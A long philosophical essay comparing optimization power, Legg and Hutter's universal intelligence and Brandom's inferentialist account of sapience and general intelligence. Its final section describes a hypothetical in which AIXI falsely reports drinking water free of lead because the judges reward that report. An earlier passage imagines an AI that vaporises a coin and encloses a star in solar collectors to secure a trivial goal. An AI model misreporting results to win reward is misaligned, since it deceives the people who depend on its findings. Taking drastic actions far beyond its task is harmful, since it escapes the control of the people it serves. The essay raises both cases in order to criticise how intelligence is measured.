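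Optimization power depends on how probable the result would have been with no optimizer present. A programmer who knows where her program will end up can still estimate that probability, so the program is still an optimizer for her. Another worry in the same discussion was that it would stop being one because the result doesn't surprise her, but this misreads the measure. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested a general-purpose baseline that favours outcomes with short programs, which again requires choosing a reference machine.

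### Easy targets and expensive searches

Shane Legg, who had published the universal intelligence measure with Hutter the year before, objected in the comments on *Optimization* that a target's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the whole space slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no helpful structure. Phil Goetz's example of an easy search was choosing the point nearest to zero. With 100 coordinates that can each take 1,024 values, the exact answer scores 1,000 bits, even though a program can find it by setting every coordinate to zero.

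Other readers found pairs of problems with scores that don't seem to match their difficulty. In one pair, both tasks are to output 10 million binary digits. If the digits must all be the same, only two strings qualify, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. If they must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song, many more strings qualify, so success scores less, although the task is far harder for people and their programs. Another pair comes from the discussion of Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). The first problem is to find the number that gives a required sum when added to a known number, and the second is to find settings that make a complicated logical formula true. The problems can be chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which gives them the same score, but the first takes only subtraction, while no fast general method is known for the second.

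Yudkowsky defends the measure by distinguishing how difficult a task feels to people from how much optimization a process exerts. The string of identical digits looks easy because people immediately think of a short program that prints it. Someone who could only guess strings at random, and was told only whether each guess was right, would take far longer to find it than to find a song.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with checkers. Programmers had recently produced a program that provably plays perfectly from the standard starting position. He argued that if a known solution meant no optimization was happening, as his critics' reasoning implied, then playing checkers would take no more optimization than water running downhill. He meant this as an absurd consequence, but some readers took it for his own view, so he clarified that the perfect player is the most powerful possible optimizer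 for checkers from that position, though perhaps not the most efficient. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win any number of games, but the machine still had to search for its moves in every game.

Legg rejected this defence because Yudkowsky had proposed the measure as a way to quantify "the power of a mind", and a very simple program on modest hardware can get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Legg is right about this. The defence shows that bits can describe a result without describing how hard it felt to achieve, but then we can learn little from the score on one problem about the mind that solved it.

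Another objection was that the measure ignores time and computation. If these don't matter, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a defender of the measure replied that it already accounts for them, because the score depends on what the system actually achieves. If somebody will destroy an AI in a year unless it produces something, a search that takes a century will achieve nothing. The critic largely accepted this, but added that the same search would score differently after ten minutes and after ten years. The score therefore applies to a particular system with its hardware and deadline, not to an algorithm alone.

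### Efficient and cross-domain

Yudkowsky himself divides optimization power by the resources used to achieve it. He recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers spend lines of code rather than produce them. Yudkowsky likewise counts memory and processing power as resources used. He also counts the millions of species and the immense time behind evolution's results, which is why he ranks evolution below human engineers.

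He gives no formula for the division, and the obvious one gives implausible results. Suppose a process draws outcomes at random from a very large set and keeps the best. A single draw scores about 1.4 bits on average, the best of a thousand draws about 11 bits, and the best of a million about 21. Bits per draw fall from 1.4 to about 0.01 and then to about 0.00002, so by this ratio the most intelligent policy is to draw only once. It is fairer to give two systems the same resources and compare their results, or to fix the result and compare the resources each system used.

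The word "cross-domain" excludes Legg's trivial programs, such as one that sets coordinates to zero and can do nothing else. Yudkowsky finds human intelligence and natural selection more interesting than a beaver building a dam because they work in many domains, including new ones. For example, people who drill miles into the ground for geothermal energy to light their homes have the same goal as candle-makers did, but they achieve it using physics that the candle-makers never suspected.

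By these criteria, a process is intelligent to the extent that it hits small targets in many different domains while using few resources. This is only an outline of a definition. Skill makes no difference at fair roulette, a small difference at blackjack and a large one at chess, so a total score depends on which domains it includes and how much each one counts. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post recalled a suggestion to test the achievement of narrow goals across a standard set of environments, but admitted that this was a long way from a formal definition. Completing the definition requires choosing weights for the environments, as Legg and Hutter did.

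### Counting how much better

Armstrong objected in 2012 that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might produce a solution that takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better. He did not think such an AI was one to fear.

Several commenters saw this as a virtue of the measure. They argued that if a far rarer solution is barely better, the problem leaves little room for improvement, and the small gain doesn't reflect badly on the AI. Suppose half of all solutions give a 99 per cent chance of success. One bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point. This is a good reply if the aim is to measure the search. But Armstrong wanted to know how much difference the AI would make, and the example supports his point that many more bits can barely change the outcome.

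Measuring the size of an improvement takes a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number instead of only a rank. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a good measure should not change when someone rescales them. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring each utility u from the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log₂( Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(w)] over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(w)] over all y )

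Rescaling the outcomes' values leaves this score unchanged, but they were unhappy that it depends on the worst outcome, even one that cannot happen. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0, reaching the best one scores 0.93 bits. Adding a fourth outcome worth minus a million, with a probability of zero, raises the score to 1.58 bits.

The formula also doesn't make the distinction they wanted. They thought reaching the second-best of three outcomes should score higher when that outcome is nearly as good as the best. In the example, the second-best outcome is worth 9 and scores zero, and it would still score zero if it were worth 1, because the top two outcomes account for all the utility above the minimum in both cases.

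They also examined John Wentworth's approach, which converts utilities into probabilities by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u(x). Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built from those probabilities. The equivalence is exact, but the number of bits depends on an arbitrary choice of unit for utility. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so doubling all the utilities doubles the differences in length between outcomes.

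Actions with uncertain results raise a further problem. The natural extension of Yudkowsky's score is to average it over the outcomes an action might produce. Suppose the good outcome happens a quarter of the time by default, so reaching it scores 2 bits, and the bad outcome scores zero. An agent that does nothing then averages half a bit. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure without this fault. It gives an action credit for the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve an equally high expected utility:

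OP = the minimum of Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)] over all distributions q whose expected utility is at least that of the action

Doing nothing now scores zero. Raising the chance of the good outcome from a quarter to a half scores about 0.19 bits. The score doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit for utility, as it should not, and pointless changes add nothing to it. However, an action that makes the best outcome certain scores infinitely many bits unless that outcome was already certain by default, so the scale breaks down for a perfect optimizer.

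A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that an optimizer doesn't need utilities because it only moves things up an ordering, while an agent needs them to choose between gambles. Another approach drops the ranking of individual outcomes and looks at how a system moves between states. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* describes the intuitive picture, in which a system starts anywhere in a large set of states, the *basin of attraction*, and ends up in a small target set. Calling the target smaller requires a measure on the starting states, much as Yudkowsky's definition requires one on outcomes, because counting members may not distinguish the two sets. For example, a procedure for calculating square roots converges on the answer from any positive starting guess, but a small interval around the root contains as many numbers as there are positive numbers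 altogether.

### Intelligence and power

An agent can also have large effects while exerting few bits of optimization. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. It can never exert more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with solar collectors to power its efforts to make sure the coin is gone. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

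The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same difficulty when he told someone that intelligence was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) accepts the criticism and writes that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived by this definition.

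Patel thinks power depends mostly on authority and trust, which lead many people to cooperate with someone. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although Britain gained greatly from having many people like him.

The example is a strong objection to Patel's one-sentence definition, but a weaker one to the more careful definitions. Stalin had a party, a police force and an army to carry out his wishes. Legg and Hutter put every agent in the same environments, so no agent gets credit for holding an office that the others lack. Yudkowsky would count the resources Stalin used against him.

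Patel could answer that Stalin was not born with those resources, and that gaining them was itself a remarkable feat of optimization. But he gained them only once, and with a good deal of luck. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested measuring an optimizer's power by its average score over many reruns of its life with small details changed. We don't know whether Stalin would have come to rule in most of those reruns, but the average would at least reflect his abilities rather than his office.

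AI developers are currently making systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, but Patel doubts that this kind of skill has much to do with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. Even so, he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

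A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that human power depends on social skill because people have to combine abilities that no one person has. A great physicist may understand little about society, and Trump knows little about what physics makes possible. An AI could have both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals. Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. Whether training on tasks like coding will produce them is still disputed, and no definition of intelligence can settle that question.

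The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a "quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will at some point exceed humans in the same sense. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical. This ordinary sense is enough to rank the models, but the ranking does not show how much more control over events a more intelligent model has.

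## What makes a system sapient, and generally intelligent, on the inferentialist view?

Optimization power and universal intelligence both depend on results, so a system can score highly without being able to defend anything it does. Sapience requires being able to defend one's claims. This requirement comes from Brandom's theory of meaning, *inferentialism*, which holds that a claim gets its meaning from what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. Making a claim therefore requires being able to work out how it relates to other claims, and a system that can't do this isn't making claims, even if its output is accurate.

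### What the parrot lacks

Brandom's parrot reports red things accurately but lacks a kind of know-how. A human who calls something red can tell what the claim commits her to, what would support it, and what it rules out. She doesn't need to recite any of this, because it shows in what she goes on to accept and reject. The parrot could also learn to squawk "That's green" and "That's coloured", but it wouldn't treat the first as conflicting with "That's red" or the second as following from it.

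One of Brandom's examples shows how little a label means by itself. Someone clearing out an attic finds that every box has a red, yellow or green sticker. She can tell only that boxes with the same colour have something in common. Then she learns that the owner put red on boxes to throw away, green on boxes to keep and yellow on boxes that still need sorting. The same stickers now describe the boxes, because something follows from each colour. Sellars called the network of such connections, in which people justify what they say, the *space of reasons*.

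It follows that nobody can have just one concept, since grasping a concept means knowing how it bears on others. A language also couldn't consist entirely of observation reports. A report counts as a claim only if speakers can use it as a premise, and they need other sentences as conclusions. Sellars used this point against philosophers who wanted all knowledge to rest on pure observation that presupposed no other knowledge.

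Grasp of a concept can be partial. Brandom is willing to say that a dog believes its master is home, although the dog misses most of the contrasts and implications of "master" and "home". He gives no exact point at which partial grasp becomes enough. A toddler whose only word is "red" at first understands it little better than the parrot does, but she soon learns other words that connect with it.

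Many optimizers have what Brandom calls *practical intentionality*, which means they are directed at an object without making claims about it. A predator is directed at its prey in this way, and so is a radar-guided missile that keeps correcting its course toward a target. If the missile misses, it has no claim to retract. Brandom even includes the governor that regulated the pressure in early steam engines.

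### Commitment, entitlement and the score

Making a claim means taking on a *commitment*, and being justified in that commitment means having *entitlement* to it. A person can have one without the other. Someone who guesses is committed but not entitled, while someone who has good evidence for a conclusion she never draws has only the entitlement.

Someone who makes a claim must accept what follows from it, resolve whatever conflicts with it, and give reasons for it if suitably challenged. Her hearers may repeat the claim on her authority and refer any request for reasons back to her. In Brandom's example, a person who says that a coin is copper is committed to its conducting electricity and melting at about 1,085 °C, whether she knows this or not. She is also no longer entitled to say that it is less dense than water.

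Scorekeepers track entitlements as well as commitments. Suppose A and B are looking at a paint swatch, and A says it is red. B knows she can normally tell colours by looking, so he treats her as entitled to the claim without asking for reasons. He has claimed nothing himself, but he could now, on A's authority, tell someone in the next room that the swatch is red.

B then notices the lamp and says that its bulb is tinted red. The swatch could still be red, but B's claim is incompatible with A's assumption that the light is normal, and a white swatch would also look red under this bulb. A is still committed to the swatch's being red, but she has lost her entitlement to that claim, and B can no longer repeat it on her authority.

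A now has to defend her claim or withdraw it. She might carry the swatch to the window and report that it looks red in daylight as well, which restores her entitlement. If she withdraws instead, she also drops whatever followed only from the swatch's being red, and she is free to suggest that it is white. This is the score as B keeps it:

| Move | A is committed to | A is entitled to | B is committed to | B is entitled to |
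|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says the swatch is red | It is red, coloured and not green | All of these | Nothing yet | Repeat A's claim on her authority |
| B says the bulb is tinted | It is red, coloured and not green | None of these, but she may accept B's claim on his authority | The bulb is tinted | His own claim, but no longer A's |
| *Either* A checks in daylight and stands by her claim | It is red, coloured and not green, and looks red in daylight | All of these, and B's claim on his authority | The bulb is tinted | His own claim, and A's again on her authority |
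| *Or* A withdraws | Nothing about the swatch's colour | B's claim on his authority | The bulb is tinted | His own claim |

The score does not show what colour the swatch is. If A withdraws and the swatch was red, she has given up a true claim, but she was right to do so because she could no longer support it. Sellars told a similar story about an assistant in a tie shop who has to learn that electric light changes how the ties look.

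Nobody keeps an official score. Suppose C replaced the tinted bulb with a plain one that morning. On C's score, A never lost her entitlement and B's claim is false. Scorekeepers need to handle such differences. In another of Brandom's examples, a hunter wants to shoot a deer and mistakes a tawny cow for one, while an onlooker can see that it is a cow. From the hunter's beliefs, the onlooker predicts that she will shoot. Adding his own belief about the animal, he predicts that she will hit a cow. He might say that she believes *of the cow* that it is a deer. Brandom uses this to explain what it is for a thought to be *about* something. When people say what somebody's thought is about, they combine that person's commitments with their own.

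### Material inference and the word "if"

The step from "it is red" to "it is coloured" depends on the content of the words rather than on logical form, so Sellars called such steps *material inferences*. For example, if Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, then Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and anyone who can't see this hasn't understood "east" and "west". Similarly, if there is lightning now, thunder will follow soon. Some material inferences commit a speaker to the conclusion. If she says that something is pure copper, she is committed to saying that it conducts electricity. Others only entitle her to the conclusion, as when a falling barometer entitles her to expect a storm.

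On a more traditional view, every such step is a logical one with a missing premise. "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" would then be short for an argument that includes "If it is raining, the streets will be wet." Lewis Carroll showed in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise that missing premises can't fully explain inference. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, which says that if the earlier ones are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. Another premise of the same kind would not help, because at some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion from the premises she already accepts.

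Carroll's argument shows that some know-how has to come before stated rules. It does not rule out that only the rules of logic work this way and that the inference about rain has a hidden premise. Brandom therefore also argues that material inference explains logical validity, rather than the reverse. An inference is good because of its logical form if it is good and stays good whatever replaces its non-logical words. "It is raining and it is cold, so it is raining" passes this test with any two sentences. "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" fails when "sunny" replaces "raining". Applying the test requires already being able to tell good inferences from bad ones, so logical validity can be defined in terms of material inference, but Brandom sees no way to do the reverse. He also thinks that crediting speakers with hidden logical knowledge explains nothing, because they would show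 it only by telling good material inferences from bad, which they can do anyway.

On this account, logical words let speakers put their inferences into words, an idea Brandom finds in the early work of the logician Gottlob Frege. Without a word for "if", people can make or refuse an inference, but they can't discuss it. With "if", B can say, "If the bulb is tinted, the way the swatch looks doesn't show its colour," and A can ask him why he thinks so. "Not" similarly lets speakers say that two claims exclude each other. Brandom thinks creatures could give and ask for reasons without logical words, and that our hominid ancestors may have done so. Such creatures would be sapient, but they couldn't examine the inferences their reasoning depended on.

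This matters because using an ordinary word can commit a speaker to an inference that nobody has stated. Brandom borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. French speakers during the First World War used "Boche" for anyone of German nationality, and calling someone a Boche implied that he was barbarous and unusually cruel. A person who rejects this inference can't say that there are no Boches, because that would mean there are no Germans. She can't say that some Boches are kind either, because the word already implies that they are cruel. She can only refuse to use the word. But once someone states the inference as "If someone is German, he is cruel", others can challenge it with counterexamples such as Bach and Goethe.

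### A standing that other people grant

Commitments and entitlements are not physical properties of a speaker, so Brandom has to explain where they come from. Following Hegel, he thinks they arise from how people treat one another. He imagines a tribe whose members beat anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a rare tree. This practice makes the leaf a licence to enter the hut. The tribe might then start giving leaves as rewards, even to people who don't want to enter. Such a reward changes what its recipient may do, whether or not it changes her behaviour. In the swatch example, B likewise took away A's entitlement without doing anything physically detectable to her.

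Norms could also come from biology. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a trait's proper function is whatever explains why the trait persisted through natural selection. A heart that stops pumping is therefore malfunctioning even if nobody judges that it is, which is harder to explain on the social account. However, biological function doesn't obviously explain why A owes B a reason or a retraction when he challenges her, since her colour vision may be working perfectly under the tinted lamp.

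Copper would still melt at about 1,085 °C if everyone thought it melted at 500, so an account that bases norms on how people treat one another has to explain how a whole community can be wrong. Brandom answers that when B works out what A's claim commits her to, he uses the facts as he sees them, which A may see differently. Each scorekeeper therefore distinguishes what others think follows from what really follows. This explains how any member of a community can regard the rest as mistaken, but it is less clear what it means for all of them to be mistaken together. Brandom could appeal to a later or better-informed scorekeeper who would correct them, but then the standard depends partly on how a scorekeeper who doesn't yet exist would judge.

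### Brandom on artificial intelligence

This account doesn't mention neurons, which raises the question of whether a machine could have the standing. Brandom takes this up in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). Classical AI tried to explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to explicit rules. Brandom objects that following an explicit rule already depends on practical skill, so he proposes a version of AI that starts from abilities instead. The question is then whether an algorithm can combine some set of abilities, each of which a creature or machine could have without language, into the ability to hold a conversation.

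For example, a pupil who can multiply, subtract and compare numbers already has every skill that long division requires. She can divide by following an algorithm that specifies which skill to use at each step. The proposal for conversation is similar, but its basic abilities need not involve symbols and could include a robot's ability to track and grasp objects.

Brandom doubts that such an algorithm exists, because speakers who learn something new have to work out which of their other beliefs it affects. It might bear on any of them, depending on what else the speaker believes. AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the *frame problem*, the problem of how a system can tell what a change leaves unaffected without checking everything it knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated it by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching on the refrigerator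 turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, and any sensible thinker ignores this. But a speaker can define endless properties of this kind, and occasionally one of them matters, as whether the refrigerator is on does to somebody trying to explain an electricity bill.

A creature without language does not have this problem, because it can't pick out such properties. Brandom argues that it also can't have learned which of them to ignore. Speakers need the ability to ignore the right properties when they update their beliefs, and he sees no way to build it from the abilities of creatures that have never needed it.

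Brandom thinks children learn to talk through training. A teacher responds to what the learner does, and the learner tries again until she gets it right. Training works because of how the learner happens to be made, and it doesn't require anyone to know how to break the new ability down into old ones. This is closer to how engineers train neural networks than to classical AI.

The resemblance creates a difficulty for his argument. A neural network may acquire its abilities by training, but the finished program still consists of additions and multiplications, which a machine can do without language. A program that could really converse, as some people believe current language models can, would therefore look like a counterexample. Brandom could reply that he was asking about abilities for dealing with the world, such as sorting and tracking, and that adding numbers inside a processor isn't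 one of these. But then his argument would show only that conversation is more than a combination of animal skills, and would leave open whether a machine can converse.

Negarestani is more hopeful about machines. He agrees that adding more symbol-handling algorithms will never produce meaning, but he rejects Searle's conclusion that symbol handling is always insufficient for it. *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, a chapter of *Intelligence and Spirit* published by Urbanomic, argues that symbol handling does yield meaning when coupled with the right kind of interaction. At the most basic level, he takes meaning to be the justified use of expressions in a social practice. A symbol-handling system could therefore mean something by its output if it took part in a practice where others could ask it for justification. Searle's thought experiment includes no such practice, because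 nobody asks the man in the room to justify the correct answers he passes out.

### From sapience to general intelligence

A speaker can give and ask for reasons and still refuse to discuss certain things. An astrologer might answer detailed questions about a horoscope, admit that he had put Mars in the wrong place and withdraw a prediction, but never accept a challenge to astrology itself. He is sapient in Brandom's sense, but Negarestani and Wolfendale, who both build on Brandom's work, require more of general intelligence. On their view, a reasoner is general because none of its concepts, methods or goals is exempt from revision for reasons.

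Part of this is already in Brandom. He uses "Boche" to show that a word can contain a bad inference, and concludes that the inferences built into our concepts are as open to revision in light of evidence as our beliefs are. For him, adjusting our beliefs to fit our concepts, and our concepts to fit what we find out, is the work of reason that Socrates began.

Negarestani extends the point to the mind itself, which he describes in a conversation with Mackay as the set of faculties that give the world a structure a thinker can understand. Intelligence, on his account, determines what to think and do with those faculties. He argues that nobody can coherently decide this while treating the set as fixed, since the best answer might involve changing it. He takes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann the idea that reaching "new facts of experience" requires people to criticise themselves as observers,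 including the habits of thought that evolution gave them.

Negarestani argues in his e-flux essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" that no belief or goal should be exempt from rational challenge. He holds that only reason can assess or revise reason. If someone gives a reason for declaring a belief or goal off limits, others can challenge that reason like any other. If she gives none, she is asking them to accept what he calls superstition. In his view, people who commit themselves to reason must also let it change their idea of what a human being is.

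The dilemma shows that nobody can use reasoning to put a commitment permanently beyond challenge. But a reasoner can't question everything at once, because every challenge relies on other claims that are not in question at that moment. Sellars had made this point about science, which he said can put "any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". Answering to reasons at all also seems to be one thing a reasoner can't give up while remaining a reasoner. Particular rules of logic are open to debate, and some mathematicians have given reasons for rejecting the rule that every statement is either true or false. But somebody who stopped caring whether her claims conflicted would no longer be revising anything for reasons.

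Goals come under the same demand because, on Kant's view as Brandom presents it, actions are commitments just as judgements are. Suppose a dispatcher at a food company wants to shorten delivery times. A colleague asks why, and she answers that the food must arrive fresh. The colleague points out that refrigerated vans would keep it fresher than faster ones, so she drops the goal of speed. A follower of Hume would say that she has only changed the means to a goal she still has, fresh food. Negarestani's position has the stronger requirement that a reasoner be able to keep asking such questions without ever reaching a goal that no reason could count for or against. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether reasons can apply to every goal. The argument from superstition doesn't settle the dispute, because Hume thought that the most basic desires are neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

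Negarestani uses the idea to criticise narrow AI. People chose the goal of making excellent coffee to suit their own tastes, and he asks why an AGI would want to pursue it. In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a review of Negarestani's book, Moynihan (2019) contrasts intelligence as "the power to be correct" with intelligence as "mere power". He quotes Negarestani as writing that intelligence involves "making something better", which is more than surviving or collecting reward. A reasoner that can't question its goal can't ask whether the result is better, although being able to ask doesn't guarantee that the answer will suit anyone else.

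In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Wolfendale adds a reason to think that methods can change as much as this view requires. He separates the conditions that make a kind of thinking possible from the limits on where that thinking can go. People locate sounds with a shortcut that depends on the distance between their ears, but Wolfendale denies that all thinking must therefore consist of shortcuts adapted to a particular body. His favourite counterexample is Stephen Smale's proof that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing, if its surface is allowed to pass through itself. No physical object can do this, and at the time nobody could picture the process. Several mathematicians eventually worked out a way together, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. They were thinking about the same thing even though they started from different sensory experience.

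The example from mathematics shows that a thinker's starting equipment need not determine which methods it ends up with. This kind of generality requires that, because it concerns what a reasoner can question rather than how many tasks it can already do. However, one example can't show that every limit is removable.

It is less clear whether a reasoner must actually revise its goals or only be open to doing so. If openness is enough, nearly every adult speaker has general intelligence, including people who have never questioned a goal. Mackay reads Negarestani more strictly, saying in his introduction to their conversation that intelligence which stops expanding and is "trapped in a box" ceases to be intelligence. On this reading, the astrologer fails the test until he allows questions about astrology, and many other people would fail it much of the time. The openness reading fits better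 with Brandom's idea of a standing, which a person does not lose by using it badly.

### Is this only a description of human speakers?

Every conversation in this account takes place between people, so a critic might suspect that Brandom and his followers have described what human speakers do and then made it a requirement for everyone else. If so, their definition would be centered on humans, a fault Legg and Hutter tried to avoid by leaving speech and schooling out of theirs.

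Wolfendale distinguishes empirical claims about how human minds work from claims about how any possible mind works, and he thinks philosophers often mistake the first kind for the second. We can check the definition of sapience for this mistake by looking at what it requires: signals that support or exclude one another, and participants who treat one another as bound by them. Aliens who communicated in flashes of light could meet these requirements if they treated one pattern of flashes as ruling out another and required one another to defend or retract what they flashed. A newborn baby does not meet them, despite being human. A group of machines that kept score on one another would, even if no human ever joined in.

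The definition doesn't require a human body, either. Wolfendale distinguishes three things a body does for a thinker. It gives thinking a physical basis, connects the thinker causally with its surroundings, and provides an immediate practical grip on them, as when a hand closes around a cup. He thinks these can be separated, so that a brain might control a distant android or a distributed AI might inhabit a human body. Brandom is more cautious. As far as anyone knows, only living things are sentient, and he considers it an important open question whether sapience is possible without sentience.

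In his conversation with Mackay, Negarestani responds to the charge that he has made the average person the standard. He argues that people who use existing human experience as the benchmark for AGI are the ones with a narrow idea of both machines and humans. He defines both by the task of finding new forms of experience and so widening what they can understand. The reply is effective because, on Mackay's strict reading, the average person might not meet Negarestani's standard.

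One of two remaining worries is that the definition favours social beings. A solitary intelligence that had never communicated with anything would not be sapient, even if it had worked out a great deal of physics. Brandom would answer that correctness requires a difference between what seems right and what is right, and that a second scorekeeper provides this difference. But a solitary thinker could read its old notes, find a conflict and withdraw one of its earlier conclusions. This seems to count as keeping score on itself, unless one has already decided that norms must be social.

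The other worry is that the definition would be hard to apply. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes to mix remarkable insight with errors that few people would make. It defines general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, so it can credit such a system with its successes and count its errors separately. A scorekeeper has a harder decision, because the errors may be evidence that the system never had the concept. Suppose a machine proves a new theorem about triangles and then denies that a triangle has three sides. A person who said this would be joking or confused, or would not know what "triangle" means. Brandom holds that having a concept need not require accepting any fixed list of inferences, so his theory doesn't decide the case. People would have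 to rely on their experience of human learners, who usually learn how many sides a triangle has before they prove theorems about it.

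## What does each definition count as general, and can one absorb another?

An astrologer who will discuss any horoscope but never astrology itself falls short of Negarestani's standard for general intelligence. If he also speaks six languages and runs a profitable business, both Yudkowsky and Legg and Hutter would count this in his favour. The assessments differ because each definition of generality lets one thing vary and keeps another fixed.

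### What varies and what stays fixed

| Definition | What varies | What stays fixed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | The environment, which can be any computable one | The aim of collecting reward | Deep Blue, which can only play chess |
| Efficient cross-domain optimization | The domain, including unfamiliar ones | The preference ordering | A beaver, which builds dams and little else |
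| Inferentialist general intelligence | The reasoner's concepts, methods and goals | The practice of giving and asking for reasons | The astrologer, who puts astrology beyond question |

Legg and Hutter find it hard to imagine a broader measure than theirs, which already covers every well-defined environment that a program can simulate. A broader measure would have to score agents on problems outside that set. Doing so by a definite procedure would seem to contradict the *Church–Turing thesis*, the widely accepted claim that a program can carry out any procedure that people can specify exactly. If physicists found a process that no program can simulate, Legg and Hutter think it might be possible to rebuild the measure on a stronger model of computation.

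This argument is about the number of environments an agent faces. The tasks in those environments differ enormously, but in each one something outside the agent determines what counts as success.

Yudkowsky's definition covers the domains that a mind might meet in the real world, but he doesn't list them. Legg and Hutter criticise a similar definition of intelligence, "doing well at a broad range of tasks", for leaving open which tasks to use and how to judge their breadth. A fixed list of tasks is easy to cheat on, because someone could bundle together separate programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies. The bundle might get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. Yudkowsky's emphasis on new domains helps prevent this, because nobody can write a special program for a domain that nobody has thought of.

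Legg and Hutter also disagree with Yudkowsky about including efficiency in the definition of intelligence, which they consider either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limited resources are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. By Yudkowsky's definition it would be, since it would achieve the same results with fewer resources.

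The preference ordering stays fixed because an observer needs one to score anything. Suppose a woman spends ten years building a business and then gives it away because a friend has convinced her that the money would do more good elsewhere. Under the ordering that explains the ten years, giving the business away scores very badly. An observer could look for another ordering that fits her whole life, but would then be treating her as someone who never changed her mind about what mattered. For Negarestani, changing her mind for a good reason is part of general intelligence, even if she never works in more than one domain.

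### Does the score already count understanding?

One definition absorbs another if it already counts everything the other picks out. Legg and Hutter make this kind of claim when they reply to Searle that Υ already counts understanding wherever it affects performance. They aren't sure how anyone would define understanding that had no measurable effects, and they answer questions about creativity and emotion in the same way.

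The reply works for much of what inferentialists mean by grasping a concept. Suppose Brandom's parrot and a human reporter are in a room with a red-tinted bulb and get a reward for each swatch whose colour they name correctly. Five swatches are red and five are white. The parrot squawks "That's red" every time and gets five right. The reporter knows that white things look red under such a bulb, so she carries the swatches to the window and gets all ten right. Υ would include the five extra rewards she earned by knowing what counts against a claim.

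A hypothetical case shows where the reply fails. An agent tests 100 samples of drinking water for lead. After each test it reports "lead" or "no lead", and a panel of judges gives it a reward of 0.01 for each report they accept. For the first 50 samples, the judges accept whichever report the test supports. They then decide that the water is clean and reward only "no lead", although every remaining sample contains lead and the agent has shown them the results.

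On an ordinary reference machine, AIXI would switch to reporting "no lead" after a few reports of lead went unrewarded, and would continue because the new report is rewarded. If it misses three rewards before switching, it ends with 0.97. A speaker who keeps reporting lead because she has shown that it is there ends with 0.50. The difference is measurable, as Legg and Hutter require, but the measure gives the speaker the lower score.

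This environment takes many bits to describe, so by itself it hardly affects anyone's total. Including the other environments doesn't make her refusal an advantage, because AIXI has the highest possible score and a speaker who acts differently can at best tie with it. She would do better if an inspector came after the last sample and paid a large bonus for honest records. However, an environment with the inspector takes more bits to describe than the same environment without one, so it gets less weight, like the game in which the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round.

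A dishonest speaker who also reports "no lead" for the money would earn the same 0.97. He is as sapient as his honest colleague, because he knows that his report conflicts with the test and would have to defend or withdraw it if challenged. The two speakers understand lead equally well, yet their scores differ. AIXI gets the same score as the dishonest speaker, whether or not it understands anything. Legg and Hutter could fairly answer that they never set out to measure honesty, but then a higher score may reflect either greater understanding or merely greater willingness to please the judges.

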